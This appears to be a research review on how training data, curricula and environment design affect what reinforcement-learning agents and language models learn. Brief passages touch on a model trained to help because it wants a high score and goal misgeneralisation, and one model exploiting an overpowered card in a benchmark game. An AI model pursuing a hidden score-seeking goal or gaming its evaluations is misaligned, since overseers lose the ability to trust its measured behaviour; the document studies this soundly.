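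Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled every stage of training. They trained small models from scratch on computer-generated arithmetic word problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Each problem had 2 to 20 steps and a setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. An answer counted as correct only if the working was also correct.

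In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues pre-trained every model on problems of every length from setting A. The models differed in how many problems they saw from setting B, all of which had two steps. Every model then went through the same reinforcement learning on 200,000 samples, split evenly between the two settings and covering every length. To measure whether a model could solve a problem at all, the researchers gave it 128 attempts and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

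Reinforcement learning failed to carry the models' skills over to setting B when that setting had made up none or 0.1% of the pre-training data, but at 1% the models improved greatly there, even on problems with 20 steps. Whether 100,000 practice problems in setting B were useful or nearly useless therefore depended on the starting model. This is probably because reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that already succeeds occasionally, so it has nothing to strengthen in a model that never succeeds.

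The difficulty of the practice problems mattered in a similar way. Another set of models was pre-trained only on problems of 2 to 10 steps. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 steps, just beyond that range, let them solve longer problems they had previously failed in all 128 attempts. Practice on problems they had already mastered made them more reliable but didn't extend what they could solve. So the value of a training situation depends partly on what the learner can already do.

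Mid-training also helped. With total computing held fixed, combining it with reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Zhang and colleagues connect this to a gap between two families of openly available models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Qwen models respond much better to reinforcement learning, but Llama models responded about as well as comparable Qwen models after other researchers gave them mid-training on structured reasoning data. This suggests that the gap may come from earlier training rather than from how well the two networks learn.

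### Whether practice produces new combinations

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of generalisation in *OMEGA*, a collection of mathematics problems generated from templates. Exploratory generalisation means applying a known method to a harder problem of the same type. Compositional generalisation means combining methods the model has practised only separately. Transformative generalisation means dropping a familiar method for an unfamiliar one that works better. After training on matching problems, Qwen models improved clearly on the exploratory tests, only a little on the compositional tests, and hardly at all on the transformative ones.

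This seems to support Sutton and Sutskever, since practising each skill did not produce the ability to combine them. However, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for applying two in a row. The model could then handle pairs it had never practised, and longer chains. It could also combine skills in a different kind of task if it already knew the individual skills. A model trained to imitate correct solutions instead showed no comparable improvement.

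A difference in the training tasks may explain much of the conflict. In OMEGA's compositional tests, the model practised each skill on its own, so combining skills never earned a reward. Yuan and colleagues rewarded combination directly, and their model did not gain the same ability from practising single operations alone. If so, a designer who wants a model to combine its skills should include tasks that require some combining, even if they can't include every combination. Transformative generalisation remains the better evidence that the learner matters more than its experiences, because it is hard to reward a model for a strategy it never tries.

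### How a starting point can decide the outcome

Geodesic, an AI safety research group, has published a simple mathematical model of how this might happen. The rooms of coloured doors can illustrate it, in the version where the exit is always green. Suppose an untrained agent matches symbols in 20% of rooms, takes the green door in 10%, and does something useless in the other 70%. Matching symbols and taking the green door both earn a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0.

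The agent has a numerical preference θᵢ for each strategy i, and picks that strategy with probability

pᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)

Each step of training changes the preferences in proportion to

pᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

where rᵢ is the reward for strategy i and r̄ is the agent's average reward, which starts at 0.3. Both successful strategies beat the average by 0.7. But the preference for matching symbols rises by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 units, and the preference for the green door by only 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, because the agent uses it half as often. The ratio between the two probabilities therefore grows, which makes the next step still more lopsided. Geodesic proves that under smooth training the ratio keeps growing, and calls this a rich-get-richer effect.

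If the starting probabilities were reversed, the agent would end up taking the green door. Its training scores would match the first agent's at every step, so nobody could tell the two apart until they reached a room with a red exit. Geodesic's own example is a model that helps users either because it wants to help or because it wants a high score.

Real training doesn't follow these smooth equations, because it estimates each step from a limited number of attempts. In Geodesic's simulations, agents that began with equal probabilities for both strategies drifted to different strategies, depending on what they happened to try early on. Smaller batches of attempts and larger steps increased this drift. Drift is a plausible explanation for the large effects of the seeds in D'Amour's study, although those models learned from labelled examples rather than by trial and error.

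Under the same equations, the starting point determines the final strategy only when the training situations reward both strategies equally. If one room in ten has an exit that isn't green, always taking the green door earns 0.9 on average and matching symbols earns 1. An agent that strongly favours the green door may get better at that first, but with enough smooth training it will always move to matching symbols. In this model, a designer who can find situations that break a tie between strategies can therefore override the starting point's effect.

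Geodesic presents this as a source of intuitions, not as proof that language models behave the same way. The model covers a single task, so it can't show the effect of varied training. Geodesic cites an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), who built language models as deliberate mixtures of two behaviours and saw reinforcement learning amplify them in much this way. Nobody has yet shown this amplification in a language model that acquired its mixture naturally.

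### The starting model is made of data too

People who put data first have a good answer to most of these experiments. Zhang and colleagues used the same network design throughout, so their models differed because of their earlier training data, and the decisive difference was in 1% of the pre-training data. The Llama models likewise needed different data, not a new architecture, to catch up with Qwen. These results show that reinforcement learning situations have limited power on their own, but if the learner is itself largely a product of experience, they don't show that it matters more than its experiences.

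Experiments that change the network but keep all the data the same, such as OpenAI's comparison of two image-processing networks in CoinRun, are better evidence that the learner, in Sutton's sense, matters. Sutskever's comparison with people also concerns the learner in this sense, but people and models differ in so many ways that it is hard to attribute the gap to any one difference.

A designer has to treat everything the model has learned from as part of the training distribution. If a company buys a finished base model and controls only the final stage of training, earlier choices made by someone else, and perhaps never published, may have already determined how much the company can achieve with its own environments.

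### Have the learners improved since?

Models have changed a great deal since Sutton and Sutskever spoke. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of puzzle games designed to measure how quickly a system learns something unfamiliar. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The designers avoided resemblance to existing games, and compared the new games with one another by checking whether one short program could solve two of them. Scores depend on how many actions a player needs compared with people, which penalises blind trial and error. People could solve every game, but the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

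ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard test setup and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. With the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the same setup.

On this measure, the best models now learn new games at least as efficiently as people do. Sutskever could point out that they reached this level after far more training than any person has had. But someone who thought models can't cope with new tasks would not have predicted these scores.

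Part of the gain came from the adapted setup rather than from better learners or better training tasks. This setup lets a model keep its private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories so that they fit in its memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of these changes on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had received no further training.

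Training on tasks more like the test could explain another part. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. Repeated millions of times, this can produce training tasks that cover nearly everything the test could contain. The foundation cites a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. This is good evidence that the model had seen such puzzles, but weaker evidence that it had trained on millions of them.

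Developers could do the same with interactive games. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra covers how the model played but not which games it had trained on. According to the analysis, Astra turned each game into a compact set of rules in its own shorthand and then planned with them. A similar approach worked for an openly available model in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026). The system tried short sequences of moves and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the guesses it had ruled out. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard without training its weights on the test games. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together, and found no single component that explained it.

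### Learning a board game by practice

A high score on a new game could reflect either quick learning or earlier experience with similar games. Epoch AI's EBR-bench is better at separating the two because it measures how much a model improves with practice. The model repeatedly plays the opening part of *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based board game, trying to achieve 21 objectives. It can take notes between attempts.

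When Epoch AI launched the board game benchmark in July 2026, it found that models showed almost no improvement over as many as 30 attempts. The models kept losing cards to a hazard called fatigue. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 cards a round, compared with about 0.6 for expert play and 3.5 for random play. The models also tried few of the available decks, and they gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives when given a written strategy guide. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) cites these results as evidence that models "remain fairly limited by their training distributions".

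That conclusion needed revising within months. In October, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. It banned the card, although the best human player had used it too. Even without the card, the best models now score above the median human on average, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*.

Epoch AI's learning score is more informative. It compares a model's better result in two scored games after eight practice games with its better result in two scored games without practice. A model that merely knew similar games from training should do well in both cases, so the difference would be small. In July the differences were about zero or negative. By October, practice raised Claude Opus 5.5's result by 5 objectives in one version of the test, and other leading models' results by 2 to 3. An outside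 audit had criticised the note-taking arrangements for holding models back, so these figures may understate what the models can learn.

This is the clearest sign that the learners have improved, at least in how they use experience after training. It doesn't show whether the improvement came from a better algorithm or better-chosen training tasks. Developers could train a model on long tasks where careful notes help later, and the model might then take better notes in a board game it had never seen. Patel's two options would then overlap, because adding the right environments would be one way to produce a model that learns more from each new environment.

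The gap between test scores and useful work that puzzled Sutskever has not closed. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, much as the earlier models had kept returning to the same few decks.

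## The view that training situations should be chosen by where the learner fails

Zhang, Neubig and Yue found with arithmetic problems that the value of a practice problem depends on what the learner can already do. If that holds more generally, no fixed training distribution stays right for long, because situations that are too easy or too hard for the learner teach it little, and which ones those are changes as it improves. Some researchers therefore take a position between the other two. They agree that the choice of situations matters, but think it should depend on the learner, and especially on where the learner does worse than it could.

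### What one environment teaches

Schraner (2022), in *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning*, tested how well agents trained in one small grid world could solve others. Some of the 18 worlds were empty rooms with a goal in the corner, while others had several rooms, or doors that needed a key. Each agent trained for 10 million steps in one world and then attempted all 18. The agent trained in FourRooms solved 56% of them, and the agent trained in Empty-16x16, a large empty room, solved 6%.

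Two problems make this contrast less clear. "Solved" here means an average reward above zero, which an agent can get by reaching the goal occasionally. The Empty-16x16 agent also failed in the environment it was trained in, because its training collapsed partway through, so its score is poor evidence about the effect of training in an empty room. Agents trained in the three smaller empty rooms are a fairer comparison. They solved between 22% and 33%, still well below FourRooms.

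Schraner also trained six automatic teachers. A teacher picks one of the 18 worlds, the student practises there for 10,000 steps, and the teacher's reward depends on how the student then performs across all the worlds. After 1,000 rounds, the students solved between 56% and 67%. Five of the six beat every agent trained in a single world, and the sixth tied with the best of those. However, the students could practise in any of the test worlds, while each of the other agents had seen only one of them before the test.

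Picking worlds at random is a better baseline because it gives the student access to the same worlds. With average rewards summed over all the worlds, the best random run reached 1.75 and the best run with a learned teacher reached 4.44. So the teacher's choice of worlds helped beyond the effect of access alone.

### Regret, and why difficulty is the wrong target

A teacher with 18 worlds can try them all. An environment with billions of possible levels needs some measure of which ones are worth the time, and the most common choice is regret:

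regret(π, θ) = V(π*, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here θ is a level, π is the learner's policy, V is the expected score, and π* is the best possible policy for that level. Suppose an agent scores 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and training can use three levels:

| Level | Best possible average | Learner's average | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Winding maze | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
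| Room with the goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Domain randomisation does not use these scores. If it draws the levels with equal probability, a third of training goes to a room the agent has almost mastered and another third to a room nobody could solve.

In minimax training, the teacher picks the level where the learner scores lowest. It picks a maze with a walled-off goal every time, because its objective doesn't favour hard mazes over impossible ones, and impossible ones are easy to build. A teacher that maximises regret picks a winding but solvable maze instead, because regret includes only the failures that a better policy would have avoided.

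In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) found that minimax training failed on a simulated hopping robot. A second network pushed on the robot's joints to lower its reward, within limits that the researchers gradually relaxed. Once the second network could push at full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training. When the researchers rewarded the second network for regret instead, the task remained solvable.

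Dennis and colleagues also relate these approaches to older rules for making decisions under ignorance. Treating all levels as equally likely follows Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, preparing for the lowest score follows Wald's maximin rule, and minimising the largest regret follows a rule proposed by Savage. They prove that if the rewards for success and failure are clearly separated, and some policy succeeds in every level where success is possible, then any policy that minimises its largest regret also succeeds in all of those levels. The theorem doesn't establish whether training will find such a policy.

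### How the main methods pick levels

The formula is hard to use in practice because nobody knows the best possible score in a newly generated level. The methods differ mainly in how they get around this and in where their levels come from.

Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, trains a second agent, the antagonist, as a stand-in for the best policy. A network called the adversary builds a level by placing the agent, the goal and then the obstacles, one at a time. The antagonist and the protagonist, which is the agent the designer wants to train, each attempt the level several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score. Training rewards the adversary and the antagonist for raising this number, and the protagonist for lowering it.

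In the winding maze, the adversary gets a reward of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 if the antagonist finds the goal at least once. If the goal is walled off, both agents score 0, so the adversary's reward is also 0. If the agents also get more reward for reaching the goal quickly, the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. As the protagonist learns to solve these levels, only harder ones give the adversary any reward, so the training distribution becomes a curriculum without anyone ordering the levels by difficulty.

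In prioritised level replay, a random generator builds the levels and the method only chooses which ones to repeat. It relies on the value function, which many agents learn alongside their policy and which predicts how much reward they will collect from their current position. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020), which introduced the method, scores each level by how wrong those predictions were on the agent's last attempt, since large errors suggest that there is still something to learn. The method stores the highest-scoring levels. Before each attempt it either draws a new level or replays a stored one, favouring levels that have high scores or have not been used recently. In the example, it would keep returning to the winding maze for as long as the agent's occasional successes there were hard to predict.

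Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, changed the scores to estimates of regret and stopped training the agent on new random levels. The agent plays each new level only so that it can be scored, and learns only from replayed levels. They reasoned that random levels have little structure, so learning from them pulls the policy towards doing well in unstructured levels at the expense of its worst cases.

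Randomly scattered blocks rarely form a good maze, and useful levels become rarer as the agent improves. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by editing levels that have already proved useful. Its method, ACCEL, can start from an empty room. After the agent trains on a stored level, ACCEL makes a few random changes to it, such as adding a block or moving the goal. The agent then plays the edited level without learning from it, and ACCEL keeps the level only if the estimated regret is high. From the winding maze, ACCEL might produce one version with the left path blocked and another with the goal on the opposite side.

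This works if small edits usually cause small changes in regret. Sometimes they won't, since a single block can seal off a goal, but an unsolvable level has no regret and should drop out at the next step.

### What the methods achieved

Dennis and colleagues tested their agents on human-designed mazes that never appeared in training. PAIRED's protagonists solved 40% of trials in a maze called Labyrinth and 18% in another called Maze. Agents trained by domain randomisation solved none in either, and agents trained by minimax solved 10% and 0%. All three methods used the same training environment, so the improvement came from which of its levels the agents trained on.

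Both the original version of level replay and the one that learns only from replayed levels clearly outperformed PAIRED, even though they had trained for 250 million steps and PAIRED for 3 billion. This was a problem for the idea of a learned designer, since random search with a good filter had beaten it.

In a car-racing game, Jiang and colleagues found a worse problem with PAIRED. Its adversary discovered tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the protagonist drifted towards policies that drove badly even on simple tracks. The tracks also became simpler as training went on. PAIRED scored lower than domain randomisation on copies of 20 Formula One circuits, which were too complicated for the track generator to have produced in training. The agent that learned only from replayed tracks did best, although it trained on half as much driving as the agent with ordinary level replay.

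ACCEL improved on level replay. On random mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, far larger than any in training, its agents succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 25% for agents trained with level replay. All the other methods failed. The successful agents had learned to roughly follow the left-hand wall. This rule works in mazes of this kind at any size, which helps explain why the policy carried over to larger ones.

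Parker-Holder and colleagues also trained a simulated two-legged robot to cross rough ground. On a difficult course with several kinds of obstacle, ACCEL's agents succeeded 65% of the time and level replay's 21%. On stairs, which were missing from the robot's training, success rates fell to 12% and 2%. ACCEL's relative gain on stairs was large, but its low success rate there is a fair example of how much less these methods achieve when the test needs a skill that no training level required.

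### Do the estimates measure regret?

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, noticed that the leading methods did no better than domain randomisation when several simulated robots had to steer around obstacles and each other. They suspected the estimates of regret. One common estimate, maximum Monte Carlo, takes the highest score the agent has ever achieved in a level and subtracts what the agent's value function predicts, averaged over the steps of an attempt:

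estimate = average of (R_max − V(o_t))

Here o_t is what the agent observes at step t, and R_max is its highest score so far in the level. The estimate is reasonable if the predictions are accurate, but they may not be if, for example, a robot can sense only the nearest walls. In a level that it always solves for a reward of 1, it might predict only 0.6, because what it senses looks much the same as in levels where it fails. The estimated regret is then 0.4, although the true regret is zero. In a solvable level where the robot has never succeeded, R_max is 0, so the estimate can't be positive unless the predictions are negative, although the true regret is as high as it can be. Training would therefore favour the level that the robot has mastered over the one it has yet to solve.

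To check what the estimates measured, Rutherford and colleagues collected 2,500 levels for a single robot, spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved. Maximum Monte Carlo showed no correlation with how useful a level should be for learning, and a slight one with the robot's success rate. The other common estimate, which counts only the errors where things went better than predicted, correlated weakly with usefulness but was so noisy that it also gave high scores to many solved levels. They conclude that the estimates track success rate rather than regret, which is a bit stronger than a slight correlation supports. More damagingly, neither estimate reliably identified the levels that the robot could solve only some of the time.

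Their alternative doesn't estimate regret at all. It runs the current policy several times in each of thousands of random levels, records the success rate p, and calculates

learnability = p × (1 − p)

The first factor is the chance of a success to learn from, and the second is the room for improvement. Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. It is zero for levels the agent always solves and for those it never solves, whether or not the latter are solvable. In the three-level example, learnability is 0.0475 for the open room, 0.1875 for the winding maze and 0 for the walled-off goal. Training then uses a mixture of the highest-scoring levels and new random ones, and after a while the method measures learnability again.

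Rutherford and colleagues drew 10,000 random solvable levels, identified the fraction where each agent did worst, and compared the training methods by retesting each agent on its own worst levels. For the single robot, training by learnability gave clearly better results on these levels, even after accounting for the extra computing its measurements required. The methods performed about equally well on average over all the levels.

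They also tried a score close to true regret, which they could calculate by restricting training to solvable levels. It did as well as learnability, so regret itself was a good target and the problem was estimating it. When they dropped the restriction, the same score performed badly because it favoured unsolvable levels, and in practice a designer often can't tell which levels are unsolvable.

Even true regret can select levels from which the agent can learn nothing more. Imagine two mazes that look identical at a fork, with the goal to the left in one and to the right in the other. The best policy for each maze scores 1, but no single policy can score 1 in both, so some regret will remain however long the agent trains. Rutherford and colleagues cite earlier work in which high-regret levels of this kind caused learning to stop.

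Learnability can be used in fewer settings because it needs a clear success or failure and a simulator fast enough to run thousands of levels just to choose among them. The tested version also assumes that the same action always has the same effect.

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) uses such a simulator. It builds two-dimensional physics puzzles out of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The aim is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red, but depending on the parts, this can mean walking, grasping or playing pinball. The simulator can generate tens of millions of puzzles, most of them trivial or impossible. In preliminary experiments, level replay and ACCEL did not improve on domain randomisation, so *Kinetix* selects levels by learnability instead.

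The resulting agents solved most of the small puzzles in a hand-designed set they had never seen. They solved fewer of the medium ones, and progress on the large ones was slow and uneven. The filter can only choose from the random puzzles the generator produces, and Matthews and colleagues suspect that a larger share of the big ones can't be solved, which would leave less for the agents to learn from.

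### When the designed levels teach something else

All these methods assume that the designer wants good performance in every solvable level, but designers usually want it in a particular kind of level. Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023) found in *How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that automatic design can produce training levels that are not of that kind.

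They first looked at why level replay helps when the set of levels is fixed. The explanation starts from a known limit on the generalisation gap:

gap ≤ √(2D² × I / n)

Here n is the number of training levels, D is the width of the range of possible scores, and I measures how much the policy depends on which level it is in. An agent that has memorised its levels has a high I. An agent has to recognise which level it is in to predict its reward perfectly in each one, so very small prediction errors suggest memorising. Level replay gives less practice in levels where these errors are small. In Procgen, this improved test scores more than training scores, as one would expect if it mainly discourages memorising. Choosing levels to minimise I directly gave the smallest gap between training and test scores, but it damaged training performance too much to be worthwhile.

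By the formula, making n larger by generating new levels should also help, but doing so caused problems. Garcin and colleagues built 512 grid-world levels in which green moss tends to lie near the goal and orange lava tends to lie far from it. The agent can see only a short distance, so a good policy follows the moss and avoids the lava. The generators used in domain randomisation, level replay and ACCEL did not take this rule into account, so they produced many levels where the moss was unrelated to the goal's location or led away from it.

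Agents trained on the generated levels did fairly well on similar levels but poorly on the ones that mattered, which were the original 512 levels and new ones that followed the same rule. Their generalisation gap was small only because they did poorly on both. Garcin and colleagues call this over-generalisation, and measure it as the agent's average score on the levels it trained on minus its average score on the original set. They compare it to goal misgeneralisation, because the agents were capable but had learned the wrong policy for the task. A theorem about proxy goals offers a more hopeful connection between regret and goal misgeneralisation, but it can't help if the levels reward the wrong thing.

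The proposed remedy is to generate levels that resemble the originals. A network learns to compress and reconstruct the 512 levels, then blends pairs of them to make new ones. Training mixes these with the originals and favours the levels that the agent predicts badly. On new levels that followed the rule, this method scored 1.25 times as much as the next best. On unusual levels that still followed the rule, it solved twice as many as its closest competitor, uniform training on the original 512. The evidence comes from one small grid world and three training runs per method. Still, it shows that a designer who lets a program choose the levels must somehow specify which levels count, and that a set of examples is one way to do so.

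### Practising in easier conditions

*The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) reports cases where training should not copy the conditions of use as closely as possible. The name comes from tennis, where a player might learn the strokes better indoors, without wind, even for a match outdoors.

The experiments used 60 variants of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. In the noisy variants, random changes to the rules allowed normally impossible events, such as a ghost jumping to a distant square. One agent trained in a noisy variant and another in the normal game, then both were tested in the noisy variant. In many of the variants, the agent trained in the normal game scored higher. The same happened with more orderly changes. For example, agents that had practised against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents that had practised against the teleporting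 ones.

The effect did not always appear. Agents trained in the normal game usually did as well as those trained in the noisy one, or better, when both had practised much the same positions and moves. When the positions differed, agents trained in the noisy game, which was the target, tended to do better. This would make sense if noise makes it harder to tell which moves work, while an agent learns nothing about positions it never visits.

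Most of these agents were very simple. They trained for only 1,000 games and kept a separate estimate for every combination of position and move, so they could not apply what they learned in one position to a similar one. Bono and colleagues leave open whether the effect holds as well for large networks, but it fits with what Garcin and colleagues found. Clean Pac-Man and noisy Pac-Man require nearly the same policy, so practising in the easier one does little harm. Levels where moss leads away from the goal require the opposite policy.

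### Does the order change what is learned, or only how fast?

If an agent would learn the same policy from the levels in any order, a curriculum would save computing but give the designer no extra control. Xi and colleagues' BabyAI experiment provides some evidence for this. The order of the tasks changed the model's final score by less than four points, and we can't tell from the final scores whether the lower-scoring runs would have caught up with more training.

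The choice mattered much more in other experiments. Schraner reports an earlier project on simulated football in which ordinary training ended with an average reward of −1.4 per match against the hardest opponent. The average rose to −0.48 when the opponent's difficulty increased on a fixed schedule, and to 1 when the difficulty increased in very small steps whenever the agent was winning comfortably. A curriculum of full matches against easy, medium and hard opponents did worse than no curriculum, at −2.08. So going from easy to hard isn't enough if the first step is too hard or the later ones are too large. Parker-Holder and colleagues likewise found that starting from simple terrain was especially important for their walking robot.

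Matthews and colleagues then trained their general agent on single difficult puzzles, and it solved some on which an agent trained from scratch made no progress. The comparison was unequal, because the general agent had already trained for billions of steps. But more of the same practice would probably not have helped the agent trained from scratch, since it wasn't improving.

The arithmetic of rewards suggests why both kinds of result occur, for language models as well as for game agents. A common way to train a language model is to let it attempt each problem several times and reinforce the attempts that score above the average. If every attempt gets the same score, none is above average and the model learns nothing. With eight attempts and a success rate of p, the chance of this is

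p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

If a model attempts a problem eight times, all eight attempts fail less than 1% of the time when its success rate is one half, and 92% of the time when its success rate is 1%. Problems with a 1% success rate still teach the model something eventually, so leaving them until later mostly saves time. At a success rate of zero, every attempt fails, and practice on the problem itself will not help. Easier problems might then raise the success rate above zero, in which case the curriculum determines whether the model ever learns to solve the hard ones. Zhang, Neubig and Yue's results fit this pattern, since practice just beyond what their models had mastered extended what the models could solve.

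## Do skills learned by self-play in games carry over to other tasks?

Baker and colleagues trained hide-and-seek agents that invented a series of clever strategies, but this gave the agents little advantage on other tasks. Ilya Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that self-play between competing agents is too narrow, because it is good only for developing skills such as negotiation, conflict and strategy. Since June 2025, however, several research groups have reported that language models get better at mathematics after training on games.

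Language models might gain more from games than the hide-and-seek agents did, because they can write out their reasoning before they move. A habit of working through every case in words could help them solve equations as well as play cards. But a higher mathematics score after game training doesn't prove that such a habit carried over. The model may have learned from something else in the training, such as a stronger model's reasoning, or the training may have brought out an ability it already had.

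### Three small games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker and a negotiation game. Kuhn Poker is a three-card version of poker in which each player holds one card and decides whether to bet. In the negotiation game, players trade resources that each values differently. A single model plays both sides and gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Training then reinforces everything the model wrote in the games it won, including its reasoning.

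Some seats are easier to win from than others, so the method keeps a running average for each game and seat, and subtracts it:

advantage = result − average result for this game and seat

The training method subtracts each player's average score from its result. If the first player in Tic-Tac-Toe averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win, worth 1, counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model soon stopped reasoning and replied with only its moves, and its scores on reasoning tests fell.

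With the correction, the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base improved its average score across eight benchmarks from 34.0 to 44.5. Six of the benchmarks test mathematics, and the other two test science and general knowledge. Training on Kuhn Poker alone reached 43.4, so the other two games added only about a point.

Liu and colleagues also trained the model to imitate 25,000 game records from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, but it scored only 39.7. Performance collapsed when the model trained against an opponent that moved at random. Training against fixed opponents, such as Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, helped at first, but then progress levelled off. The model's win rate against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5%, while in self-play it stayed close to 50% because the opponent kept improving. Liu and colleagues interpret the rising win rate as a sign that the model was exploiting Gemini's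 weaknesses, but it could equally reflect better play. The levelling-off on the benchmarks is therefore better evidence that training against a fixed opponent eventually stops helping.

To find out which reasoning habits had carried over from the games, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to label the reasoning in 290 game records and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the game records and 71% of the solutions, while expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the game records but only 28% of the solutions. These habits became more common as the mathematics scores rose, which is consistent with transfer, but a model that was improving at mathematics for some other reason might also analyse more cases.

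Another comparison suggests that part of the gain may have come from learning to read the rules and give a usable answer, which other kinds of post-training also teach. Base models have had no training in following instructions. The researchers tested their models against Gemini-2.0-Flash in the three training games and three new ones. The base model won 18.7% on average and the model trained on all three games won 59.5%, but the ordinary instruction-tuned model won 57.6%. In the dice game Pig, the base model won 0.2% of the time, whereas the instruction-tuned model and every game-trained model won at least 97%.

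### Snake and rotated objects

In *Play to Generalize* (2025), Xie, Ma and colleagues used two visual games to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that accepts images as well as text. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a ten-by-ten board, and the model has to name the best and worst next moves from a given position. In Rotation, it is shown two views of an object and has to decide whether the object has turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The language model did not learn by self-play in either game, and a separate, much simpler network played the Snake games that supplied the positions. The experiment therefore tests whether training on games carries over to other tasks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of self-play.

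After training on both games, the model's average on three visual mathematics benchmarks rose from 47.7 to 50.6. A model other researchers trained on mathematics problems scored 50.1. The gains were larger in geometry (44.8 to 57.1) and on arithmetic questions about scenes of 3D blocks (54.9 to 81.7). However, the model trained on mathematics reached 79.3 on the block scenes, so most of that gain didn't require training on games.

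The prompts may also account for some of the mathematics gain. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o write reasoning hints for Snake, such as advice to calculate the distance to the nearest apple. Training on Snake alone with these hints raised the mathematics average to 49.4. Without them, the average rose only 0.3 points above the starting model, to 48.0, but the block-scene score still rose to 80.4. Snake itself seems to have taught the model something about space, while much of the small improvement in mathematics seems to have depended on prompts that told the model to do mathematics.

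Each game helped most with questions that resembled it. Snake, which is played on a grid, helped more with questions about coordinates and algebraic expressions, and Rotation helped more with those about angles and lengths. This gives designers some idea of what a game will teach, although the comparison covers only two games.

### What a win reinforces

A model can win a hand of poker by calculating the expected value of each option, or by remembering that a king beats a queen. Only the calculation helps in mathematics, but a reward for winning reinforces both. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, therefore argue that plain self-play teaches game-specific habits along with reasoning that would work in other tasks. They also think games give too little practice in adapting, since the rules stay the same, whereas each step of a mathematics problem can change what needs solving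 next.

Their remedy is to have GPT-4 read the reasoning and adjust the reward:

adjusted advantage = φ × (advantage from the result) + 0.2 × ψ

φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the reasoning would apply outside the game. ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens and adapts from turn to turn. Suppose a win has an advantage of 0.6. If the model relied entirely on game-specific habits and its reasoning didn't develop, φ and ψ are both 0 and the advantage drops to 0. If both scores are 1, the advantage rises to 0.8.

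Feng and colleagues reran SPIRAL on Qwen3-4B-Base for comparison, using its published code, and got weaker results than Liu and colleagues had. The model's score on one mathematics competition, AMC 2023, fell from 50% to 45%, and its score on another, AIME 2024, stayed at 10%. Its average over the same eight benchmarks Liu and colleagues used rose from 33.1 to 37.5, a gain of 4.4 points, compared with 10.5 in the original study. Using φ alone raised the average to 40.8, and adding ψ raised it to 43.3. The full method also raised the AIME score from 10% to 20%, but AIME has only 30 questions, so this gain amounts to three more correct answers.

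The improvement from φ supports the diagnosis, but GPT-4 was told to give high marks for expected-value calculations and systematic case analysis, so the model was directly rewarded for reasoning in a mathematical style. It may have learned as much from GPT-4's marking as from the games. Plain self-play also taught more than narrow habits. Human raters who didn't know which model they were reading scored the abstractness of reasoning at 3.24 out of 5 for the plain self-play model, compared with 2.48 for the base model and 4.06 for the full method.

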